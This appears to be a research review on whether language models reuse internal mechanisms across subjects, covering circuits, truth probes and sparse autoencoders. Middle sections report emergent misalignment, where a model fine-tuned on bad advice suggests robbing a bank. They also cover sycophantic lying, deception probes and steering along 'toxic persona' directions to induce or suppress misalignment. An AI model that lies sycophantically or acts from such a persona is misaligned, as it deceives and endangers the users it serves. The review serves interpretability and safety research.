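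The researchers next looked for the neurons that do the adding. The feed-forward block has about 14,000 neurons, and each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. They selected neurons whose vectors lay substantially along the directions that carry the answer, using the same threshold for every task. This gave 28 neurons for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons for hours, months and weekdays were among the 28 for sums. Switching off those 28 reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%.

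One of the 28 neurons reacts in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". It also reacts to "seventeen hours after 16:00", because the tens digits don't affect it. The neurons form one group per circle. Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of its group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the position of the total. Two neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. Without them, the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers, such as "January" or "March" when the answer is "February".

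This is strong evidence that one mechanism serves several subjects and that the model relies on it. The three calendar tasks share ordinary addition, rather than the method for going round a cycle that a person might have expected. This resembles the efficient code for chain reactions, in which one rule serves every domain and each domain needs its own conversion. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 into February. They tested one model, and only on questions that move forward in time. The subjects are also unusually easy to connect, since people already write months and hours as numbers.

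Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses parts of its addition mechanism in texts that don't mention addition. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the size of the total and one that works out its last digit. The last digit depends on a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. *Polymer* began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. Llama also uses last digits, through its circle of ten steps, although a different company trained it and researchers studied it with a different method.

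### Circuits learned one task at a time

A result in Desai and Pendharkar's *Artificial Unintelligence* (2026) seems to contradict this. They tested mainly Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on nine cyclic tasks, including months, weekdays, musical notes and letters of the alphabet. For each of the seven tasks that met their criteria, they trained a filter to find a small set of neurons in layer 20 that preserved at least 80% of what the layer's feed-forward neurons contributed to the right answer.

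The sets overlapped little. For the typical pair of tasks, 12.2% of the neurons in either set were in both, so two sets of 100 neurons would share about 22.

They then tested whether neurons selected for one task could help with another. With months as the source and weekdays as the target, for example, they ran a weekday question, switched off the neurons selected for months and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. They then set those neurons to their values from a month question, at the corresponding point in the cycle, and measured how much of the loss this restored. Values from a question with the same step, such as "one forward", restored 0.651 more of the loss than values from a question with a different step, where 1 is the whole loss.

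This experiment suggests more sharing than the overlap figure does. Switching off neurons from the month set also affected weekday questions. The effect met the minimum size for study in 161 of the 168 combinations of two tasks and a step, although that minimum was low. Weekday questions must therefore use some neurons that the search for a weekday set left out.

A search for a small sufficient set will leave out neurons whenever several can do the same work. If both tasks used the same pool of 450 neurons and any 100 of them were enough, two random choices of 100 would share about 22, the overlap that Desai and Pendharkar found. Chen and colleagues, cited in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), found that several circuits with little overlap can support a single task. A good baseline would be the overlap between two sets learned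 for the same task from different random starts. Desai and Pendharkar used three starts for each task but do not report that overlap.

The two studies also used different tasks. Desai and Pendharkar used only steps of one or two places, forward or back, and their prompts stated the order of the cycle. A model could answer by finding the neighbouring item in the prompt, without doing any addition. It could also use attention heads like those Gould and colleagues had found earlier, which move weekdays, months, letters and numbers one place forward. Feucht and colleagues used steps of up to two full cycles, which are harder to handle by either method. Desai and Pendharkar did test a version of Llama-3.1-8B, but at layer 14, well before the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the addition, and that test produced only ten usable comparisons.

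Desai and Pendharkar compared the matching transplant with three controls: values from a question with the wrong step, values from the opposite side of the cycle, and values in randomly chosen neurons. The matching transplant beat the average of the three controls by 0.252 and the wrong-step control by 0.651. If the three controls count equally, it beat the other two controls by only about 0.05 on average. The transplanted values therefore seem to carry the step and little about the starting point, and the selected neurons may not have been much better at carrying the step than random ones.

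The results don't conflict directly. Both studies suggest that finding months or weekdays arranged in a circle tells us little about how a model moves from one item to another. Feucht and colleagues provide good evidence for a shared adder in Llama, and the low overlap in Qwen is weak evidence that its tasks use separate mechanisms.

### Several circuits for one task

If circuits for months and weekdays differ, it helps to know how much circuits differ within a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of items involved. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and one variant adds a third person. In another task, the model reads which objects are in which boxes and has to name the contents of one box.

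For each variant, the researchers kept the 5% of the model's connections that seemed most important, then tested whether this circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour on another variant. They did this in three models, with 136 pairs of variants in all.

| Task | Both circuits worked on the other variant | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
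| What is in the box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Other failures may have been small, because the researchers counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure.

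Two tasks may still share a mechanism when a circuit for one works on the other but not the reverse. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. The harder problem may use everything the easier one needs and something more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. None of them involved addition, but there were only five addition pairs, all in one model.

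Overlap poorly predicted whether circuits could replace each other. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. These figures compare connections, so they aren't comparable with those of Desai and Pendharkar, who compared neurons. They are still another reason to test circuits by swapping them as well as counting their common parts.

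Rai and colleagues also showed how a search can make separate mechanisms look like one. Their search on an equal mixture of sums and box questions returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. Of the connections in the combined circuit, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits and 70% to only one. A circuit found by pooling texts on many subjects could therefore be several separate circuits combined. Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each task separately before swapping states between them.

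There is some evidence of reuse outside arithmetic. According to Desai and Pendharkar, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuit for the Mary-and-John task shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for a task about coloured objects. They repaired the model's performance on one of the tasks by editing four of the shared heads. However, both tasks involve picking the right item from a short text, so they are much more alike than medicine and law.

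### One concept, many operations

The adder in Llama applies one operation to several kinds of input. A model that reasons across subjects also needs a single representation of a concept that many operations can use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence of such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares it to a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once.

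The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. If h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ and h_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

over positions in a thousand texts. This matrix estimates how a small change at layer ℓ usually affects the final vector. Combining it with the output layer gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out what a direction generally does, whatever the model happens to be doing with it in a particular sentence.

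They then swapped the strengths of two directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged. When the directions were those for "France" and "China", the same swap changed the model's answers about the country's capital, main language and continent to the correct ones for China. These questions use different facts, so the model must be able to use the same representation of a country in several operations.

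The method also changed intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. Asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the model normally answers 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model normally answers with the Chinese for "big". Replacing the English words "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese for "long".

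The researchers tried 192 of these exchanges, with four questions each about countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. The exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction before the exchange.

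Claude may represent small numbers in some other form, perhaps one like the circles in Llama, or the directions for number words may be the wrong ones to examine. Larger numbers do sometimes appear along such directions. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in turn.

For 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate concept, the researchers split the model's representation of that concept into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word directions typically held only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the swap from affecting the word directions in later layers. For this kind of question, the model relies mainly on a small, shared part of the representation.

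Other tasks don't depend on that part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The model seems to hold the language of the passage in more than one form, one for answering questions about it and another for writing in it. A representation can therefore serve many purposes without being the only place where the model stores the information.

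### Analogies between subjects

To draw an analogy, a model must recognise the same relation between different things. In the France experiment, each question states the relation in words, such as "the capital of", and the exchange changes only the country. To see that a compost heap is like an atom bomb, a model has to find the relation itself.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers removed Sonnet 4.5's ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still did well on multiple-choice exams, on judging whether a review was positive and on picking the odd one out, but its performance on completing analogies fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with nothing removed.

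This suggests that completing analogies depends on the widely available representations, but it doesn't show that the model uses one representation of the relation for both halves of an analogy. The same removal also damaged translation, summaries and sonnets, so the effect isn't specific to relations. The basic method also has directions only for single tokens, so it is poorly suited to a concept such as "chain reaction", though the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

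These studies therefore offer little evidence of abstractions richer than arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues traced addition from its inputs to particular neurons and swapped its results between subjects. None of the other experiments does this for a relation that connects subjects as different as nuclear physics and gardening.

A comparable test could start with a passage about neutrons splitting atoms that never uses the words "chain reaction". Researchers would look for the internal state that represents each event causing several more, and copy it into the model while it reads a passage about a warm compost heap. If the model then predicted that the heap would heat up faster and faster, it might be using the same representation for both subjects. They would also need to copy in a state from a passage about steady growth, such as a bath filling from a tap. If that had the same effect, they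 would have found only a representation of things increasing.

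## Testing one direction in many subjects: truth and misconduct

Unlike chain reactions, true and false statements occur in every subject, so if a model stores any abstraction once for all subjects, truth is a good candidate. To test this, researchers collect true and false statements about one subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan", and train a linear probe to separate them. The probe's weights define a truth direction. The researchers then apply the probe unchanged to another subject.

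The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0.

### Why transfer is hard to interpret

A probe trained on one set of statements can fail on another even when both sets share a truth direction. Suppose a model represents each statement that a city is in a country with two numbers. The first is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +3 if the city and the country often appear together in text and −3 if they don't. "Paris is in France" becomes (1, 3) and "Paris is in Japan" becomes (−1, −3). The simplest probe subtracts the average false vector from the average true one, which gives the direction (2, 6), so the probe relies mostly on the second number.

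The probe fails on negated statements. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, and its vector (1, −3) scores 2 − 18 = −16. "Paris is not in France" is false, and its vector (−1, 3) scores +16. The false statement scores higher than the true one, so the AUROC is 0, even though the first number in each vector separates true from false in both the affirmative and negated sets. Training on both sets at once fixes this, because the second number averages out and leaves the direction (2, 0).

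A probe trained on several subjects together can succeed even if the subjects share no common truth direction. Suppose a model represents each statement with two numbers, using the first only for the truth of statements about cities and the second only for the truth of sums. A true city statement is (1, 0) and a true sum is (0, 1). A probe trained on both sets finds the direction (1, 1) and classifies everything correctly, although the model has two separate truth directions. Testing on a subject left out of training is more informative, since the probe can't have learned that subject's own direction.

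### Seven tasks and five kinds of truth

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues concluded that language models have several truth directions that can't be reconciled. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from seven data sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each data set, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes transferred well between similar sets of general-knowledge questions, but much worse between most other pairs of data sets. The cosine between two probe directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was mostly below 0.5. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

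A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" is too strong a word. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Better evidence for separate directions is that probes trained on six of the data sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set. No weighted sum of the six separate probes closed the gap. A probe trained on all seven sets came close to the specialised probes, but so did the sum of the seven specialised probes, as we would expect if the model had separate directions like those for cities and sums.

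Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much more transfer in Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times as large. They tested five kinds of truth: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics, where the labels reflect whether people generally consider an action right. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The probe's direction may track something like whether a statement agrees with the body of knowledge it refers to. It can't simply track what is real, because it also works on statements about fiction.

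Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on two further data sets, scoring about 0.55 on both. The first tested sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the second, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies because they went against the user's expectations. A probe trained on the second data set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which is less surprising because that data set's labels partly reverse truth and falsehood.

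A probe trained on all the data sets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single set. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. However, their joint training included both kinds of lying, so the probe may have combined several separate directions. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared direction, because each of those probes was trained on only one kind.

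Some of the separation between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods arises late in training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before the 70B model was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. A model's representations of two domains can therefore become less alike as training continues.

### What predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues also examined why some pairs of domains transfer and others don't. The ordinary cosine between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.56). A version that takes account of how much the data vary in each direction accounted for 98%:

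cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the test vectors have two unrelated coordinates, one varying by about 10 and the other by about 0.1. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is +0.98, because they differ only on the coordinate that hardly varies. Such uneven variation is common in real models. Ying and colleagues' vectors had 8,192 dimensions, but the effective number of dimensions was below 100.

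The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so any probe with closely matching scores must do well too. The result confirms that ordinary cosines can be misleading, including those that Azizian and colleagues reported. It doesn't explain why a model represents two kinds of truth in similar ways, and calculating the weighted cosine for a new domain requires first training a probe there.

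### Readable directions and effective ones

To separate general truth directions from domain-specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every vector, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction classified 85% of logical statements correctly and did better in the other domains, reaching 100% on a scenario about insider trading. After removing five general directions, and others that worked only for groups of domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Each probe still worked well in its own domain but was close to chance in the others.

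In another experiment, the researchers erased the information that predicts one kind of truth and trained new probes on what remained. Some of these probes transferred to certain domains and failed completely in others. The model therefore seems to have some truth directions that work in many domains, some that work in a few, and some that work in only one. This range is the "spectrum" in the paper's title.

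They then tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added a direction to the output of one feed-forward block and measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

on 1,024 factual questions, choosing wrong answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the right answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case and about 7% less likely in the second.

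So a direction can separate true from false in many subjects without evidence that the model relies on it. Ying and colleagues point out that the comparison was somewhat unfair to the general direction. The test questions were factual, like most of the data behind the specific directions, while the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced performance even more. The effects were small in both cases, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model uses the specific directions much.

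### Negation, layers and more varied training

Real models show a pattern that resembles the invented example about Paris. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both.

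The researchers compared two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions by choosing different layers.

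This complicates an earlier result from Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that transfer from plain to negated statements was better in more capable models. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. However, they counted any score above 0.5 as a success and tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result.

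Poulis and colleagues also found transfer between subjects that have almost no words in common. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on three kinds of statements about cities. This is a cleaner test of sharing than joint training, because the probe was not trained on any statements about cities. When the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct, the score rose to 1.0. But for the city statements, the probe directions found with and without such a question were almost at right angles, so the wording of a prompt can change how a model represents truth.

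Probes transferred poorly to statements that took several steps to check. One set of statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82 on them, but one trained on a similar task with two names scored only 0.57. The model represented the truth of the longer statements to some extent, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones.

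Training probes on more varied data can help them work on new subjects. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on questions about science and common sense and on claims from a fact-checking data set. Average scores for eight models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The researchers then trained each probe on three data sets and tested it on one it hadn't seen. Scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models trained to follow instructions, but barely improved for three small GPT-2 models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the models did represent correctness, and that the earlier probes failed because they pointed in the wrong direction.

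This result may not contradict that of Azizian and colleagues, whose probes failed on a seventh data set after training on six, because the two groups measured different things. Cho and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell right answers from wrong ones that they supplied, while Azizian and colleagues tested whether probes could predict mistakes in answers the model wrote itself. A model may represent a supplied falsehood clearly and still have no comparable signal for an error in its own arithmetic.

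Cho and colleagues also steered the models. Qwen2-7B's error rate on TruthfulQA was 61% with the strongest push away from correctness and 52% with the strongest push towards it. Steering along a random direction made little difference. They steered only on the kind of data the direction came from, so this is evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that it uses the same one in several subjects.

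### A perfect score with a simple explanation

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a probe for deception transfers between subjects. Nyoma had Qwen2.5-1.5B state facts truthfully or lie about them, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject scored a perfect 1.0 on each of the others.

Nyoma warns that this result may have little to do with deception. Every lie followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the game prompt would also score 1.0 in all three subjects. When Nyoma changed both the prompt type and the model family, the average score fell only to 0.82, so the wording of the prompt may not be the whole explanation.

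This direction was also easier to read from the model's state than to use for changing its answers. Adding it to the state during an honest answer produced incoherent text and no convincing lie in eight attempts. Subtracting it during a lie never restored the true answer, also in eight attempts.

### Bad advice that spreads

Researchers can also change a model's conduct in one subject and see whether its conduct changes in others. They do this by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small, specialised data set. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

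Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that fine-tuning on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers in one of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training on incorrect answers in any of these subjects produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers to the same questions did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, a model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

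To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries on the original model. They ranked the entries by how much more active they became after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top thousand. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The researchers called the strongest the "toxic persona" entry because it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this entry's activity perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the study, whichever subject had caused the misalignment.

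Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to represent many personas from its original training text. A reckless persona is likely to give bad advice about brakes, so strengthening that persona makes the fine-tuning answers more probable. The same persona gives bad advice about money and medicine. This would explain why training finds a shared solution here, even though it often fails to merge two copies of the same knowledge. The shared part would already exist, and small training steps would be enough to strengthen it.

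The models didn't all change in the same way. Training on obviously wrong advice increased the activity of entries for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice increased the activity of one for understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. Steering with the toxic persona entry led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, so the entry doesn't produce every kind of bad answer.

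In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

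Other changes may also contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some entries become less active after fine-tuning and that reactivating them can make the model behave well again. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. If so, the bad behaviour comes partly from a general loss of control over characters and partly from a shift towards a bad one.

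### How common is the common direction?

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a single misalignment direction by comparing average internal states. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found very similar directions in models fine-tuned on different data sets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of data, including the same content in different formats.

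| Model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
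| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The direction therefore depends on the form of the training text as well as its content. Misalignment also tended to be weaker on questions that lay further from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's representation space. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answer was −0.73.

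Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still share a component. The average change after training on insecure code may include the toxic persona and much larger changes specific to code, just as the truth probe for cities mixed truth with word association. But one of Li and colleagues' experiments is hard to explain this way. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If the second direction had contained a substantial amount of the same harmful component, removing it should have lowered the rate. The result comes from a single model with a low initial rate of misalignment, so it needs repeating.

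Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared component before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers to read after two introductions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so differences in the model's vectors had to come from how it represented the speaker. Nadaf summarised these persona differences with four directions for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of directions, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets. Differences in writing style overlapped even more between subjects, at 0.801, but about 82% of the shared persona directions lay outside the shared style directions.

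Nadaf then tested whether the persona directions affect misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the directions from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing random directions instead gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

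These effects are much larger than those Ying and colleagues obtained by steering with their general truth direction. They are good evidence that this model uses a representation of the speaker's character in several subjects, and that bad advice in one subject can spread through it. However, the intervention wasn't selective, because the model also stopped giving bad advice in the subject it was being trained on. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one subject may be part of the same persona. Removing the directions may also have left the model unable to represent any bad character.

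Nadaf's results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues. Three of the fine-tuned models that Nadaf examined had changed in very similar ways, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. But all three were trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Li and colleagues also found high similarity within that group and low similarity between advice and code. Nadaf's evidence that code shares the persona directions comes from the original model, before fine-tuning.

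*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined model components rather than directions in three separate fine-tunes of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same positions in all three models, and their activity in one fine-tuned model could partly replace their activity in another. Because all three models started as copies of the same network, the heads probably had similar functions before fine-tuning. This fits Nadaf's account that narrow training strengthens something the model already shares between subjects.

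## Learned feature dictionaries across text, code, proofs and other data

Sparse autoencoders, which led researchers to the "toxic persona" entry, could in principle also reveal shared abstractions that nobody had thought to look for. For example, any dictionary entry that is active on both contracts and computer programs is a candidate for shared structure. But the dictionary is itself a trained network, and its training objective influences which entries it learns, so an entry that is active in two domains may reflect how the language model works or how researchers trained the dictionary.

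The usual objective, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|a_j|, penalises the total strength of the active entries. Some versions instead penalise the number of active entries. A common design called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest entries for each vector.

A crosscoder extends this to vectors from two or more sources, such as two layers, two models or two kinds of data. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, use a version with one encoder, a(·), and a separate decoder for each source:

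‖x_A − D_A a(x_A)‖² + ‖x_B − D_B a(x_B)‖².

Each entry then has two output directions, one per source. The crosscoder can therefore use one entry for a concept whose direction differs between the two sources, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder would need either a compromise direction or two entries.

### One entry or two

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) worked out which choice gives the lower loss. They studied models that place pictures and captions in the same vector space. Suppose such a model represents "jet" by one unit vector in pictures and another in captions, with cosine c between them. For simplicity, suppose also that "jet" is the only concept and that each input can activate only one dictionary entry.

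Their calculation uses a group penalty that other researchers designed to encourage sharing. For a matching picture and caption, the penalty on each entry is √(u² + v²), where u is the entry's strength on the picture and v is its strength on the caption. An entry with strength 1 on both adds about 1.41 to the total penalty, while two separate entries, one with strength 1 on only the picture and the other with strength 1 on only the caption, together add 2.

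Two separate entries reconstruct both inputs exactly, so their total cost is 2λ. If a single shared entry overlaps the picture direction by a and the caption direction by b, it leaves errors of 1 − a² and 1 − b², and its total cost is

2 − (a² + b²) + λ√(a² + b²).

The best shared direction lies midway between the two, where a² + b² = 1 + c. Using no entry at all costs 2. (λ is scaled here by how strong the concept typically is.)

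| Cosine c | λ | Cost of two entries | Cost of one shared entry | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | Shared |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.27 | Separate |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.73 | Shared |

The last two rows describe the same model. Whether "jet" gets one entry or two depends on λ, which the researchers choose.

The usual penalty, the plain sum of strengths, gives a different result. With it, the shared entry in the first row has a loss of 1.15 and is not the best option. In this simple setting it never can be, because λ would have to be above 1 + s for a shared entry to have a lower loss than two separate ones, and below s for it to have a lower loss than no entry, where s = √((1 + c)/2). Counting active entries doesn't favour sharing either, because each input activates one entry whether the entries are shared or separate.

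An ordinary dictionary with spare entries should therefore represent two directions separately unless they are almost identical, so a shared entry is fairly good evidence that the model uses nearly the same direction in both domains. But dictionaries often have too few working entries. Lee and colleagues prove that the best small dictionary then merges directions that can be represented well together, even if they stand for different concepts. These tend to be directions at small angles to each other. Real dictionaries also allow dozens of active entries per input, so a concept could have one shared entry and smaller ones for each domain.

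The directions differ in practice. Lee and colleagues used separately trained dictionaries for pictures and captions. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the entry in each dictionary that best detected it. The average cosine between the paired entries was about 0.49. Imperfect training could explain some of the difference, but matching entries from two picture dictionaries were closer together than matching entries from a picture dictionary and a caption dictionary.

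A model may represent two concepts as related even when they have separate dictionary entries. Lee and colleagues trained one dictionary on pictures and another on captions, then paired the entries that tended to be active on matching inputs. Using these pairs, they ranked the right caption first for 16.0% of pictures, compared with 6.1% for a single shared dictionary and 7.1% for one trained with the group penalty. As with the two copies of English that Gaber and colleagues studied, the correspondence appears only after researchers match the two sides.

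### Matching theorems

Proof assistants such as Lean 4, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath are programs that check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The same theorem looks very different in each of these four systems. If a language model represents a theorem's meaning separately from how it is written, the same dictionary entries should be active on all four versions.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tested this with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and an existing dictionary of 131,072 entries. They removed names, proofs and comments, ran each statement through the model and averaged the strengths of the dictionary entries over its tokens. They then multiplied each entry's strength by

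log(N / (1 + n)),

where N is the number of statements in the collection and n is the number that activate the entry. (Negative values count as zero.) Entries that are active on nearly everything therefore count for almost nothing. To find a Lean theorem's counterpart in HOL Light, the method ranks all the HOL Light statements by the cosine between their weighted lists of strengths and the Lean theorem's.

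The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a method scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second.

| Task | Text matching | Model's raw vectors | Dictionary, no weighting | Random dictionary, weighted | Learned dictionary, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
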